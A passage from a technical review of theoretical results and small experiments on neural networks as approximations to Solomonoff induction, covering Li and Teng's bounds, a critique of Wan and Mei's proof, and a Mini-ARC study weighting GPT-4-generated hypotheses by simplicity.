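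- We can reserve a share of the training data for hypotheses we care about. For a family with a total weight of one in a million and η = 0.01, the bound on the extra error is about 7,600. If the family gets 1 per cent of the training sequences and we still reach η = 0.01, it is about 9.
- We can train on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises rare disasters more heavily. Li and Teng show that this replaces η/w by its square root, at the cost of a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. (η then measures the excess in the squared loss.)
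- If we can sort the training hypotheses into categories, we can limit the excess loss in each category separately. The weight of a category then no longer matters.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had suggested combining program-generated data with real data, and Li and Teng count the first remedy as theoretical support for this.

A network also learns from a finite number of training sequences. Li and Teng show that as the number of sequences grows, the relative entropy becomes exponentially less likely to be much higher than the network's design and training allow. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible string. If all strings of 100 bits are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^-100, so the guarantee is useless until there are around 2^200 training sequences. The expected relative entropy may also be infinite, because a network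 may give probability zero to something absent from its training data. Li and Teng therefore use the cumulative squared error for their results about averages, since it is always finite over a fixed number of symbols.

They think their theorems help explain why large language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but poorly on some rare tasks. That seems plausible, but the paper contains no experiments.

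Some authors treat ordinary language models as approximations to Solomonoff's predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues believe that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate it, based on evidence they call preliminary. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that language models approximate it. They turn a language model into a set of programs for a string x. Each program contains a copy of x, compressed using the model's forecasts, and a random seed for continuing it. The sum of 2^-length over these programs can't exceed the program sum M(x), and it rises as the model's log loss on x falls.

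This doesn't show that the sum gets close to M(x), and Wan and Mei's proof gives no bound on the gap. We could build such programs from any computable predictor, including a bad one. They also leave the model's parameters out of the program length by building them into the reference machine, which could make the translator from an ordinary machine billions of bits long. To show that the forecasts agree, they replace M by their own sum in the ratio M(xb)/M(x), but that replacement is what they need to justify. Even if a model is close to the mixture on average, Li and Teng's result allows it to be far off on hypotheses that are rare in its training data.

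### Weighting hypotheses written by a language model

We can also ask a language model for a few hypotheses and mix those, instead of training a network to imitate the whole mixture. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on 5-by-5 grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the task is to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

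GPT-4 wrote several descriptions of the possible rule for each puzzle. Barber and colleagues then weighted each description by

simplicity × accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of cells it gets right in the examples. Simplicity falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest description on the list to about 0 for the longest. For comparison, they used Bayesian model averaging, with equal prior weights and a likelihood that depends on the numbers of right and wrong cells. Both methods predict the colour with the most weight behind it in each cell.

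| Puzzle | Hypotheses | Cells correct, simplicity × accuracy | Cells correct, Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns extend up or down alternately | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating columns, more hypotheses | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Across the three grids, the simplicity method got 56 of 75 cells right and model averaging got 53. Barber and colleagues put more emphasis on confidence. In the first puzzle, the simplicity method assigned its predictions probabilities of around 0.65 in some cells, while model averaging often assigned nearly 0.9 even though it was wrong about half the time. In the second, both methods got every cell right, so the simplicity method's lower confidence had no benefit.

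They conclude that the simplicity method spreads its weight more evenly, but they say the opposite when discussing the 20 hypotheses. The two methods give those hypotheses similar weights, the largest being 0.081 under the simplicity method and 0.098 under model averaging. But length mattered a great deal for one hypothesis, which had a weight of 0.080 under model averaging and 0.008 under the simplicity method.

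Three grids are far too few to show which method predicts better, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that larger tests with proper statistics are still to come. The study also provides little evidence about the universal weights. If the descriptions on a list range from 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words), the straight-line rule gives a 20-token description twice the prior weight of a 30-token one. Under 2^-length, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1 even if each token counted as a single bit. The two methods also measure fit differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prior weights. In the puzzle with alternating columns, no description on either list captured the rule completely, so the correct hypothesis effectively had zero weight under both methods.
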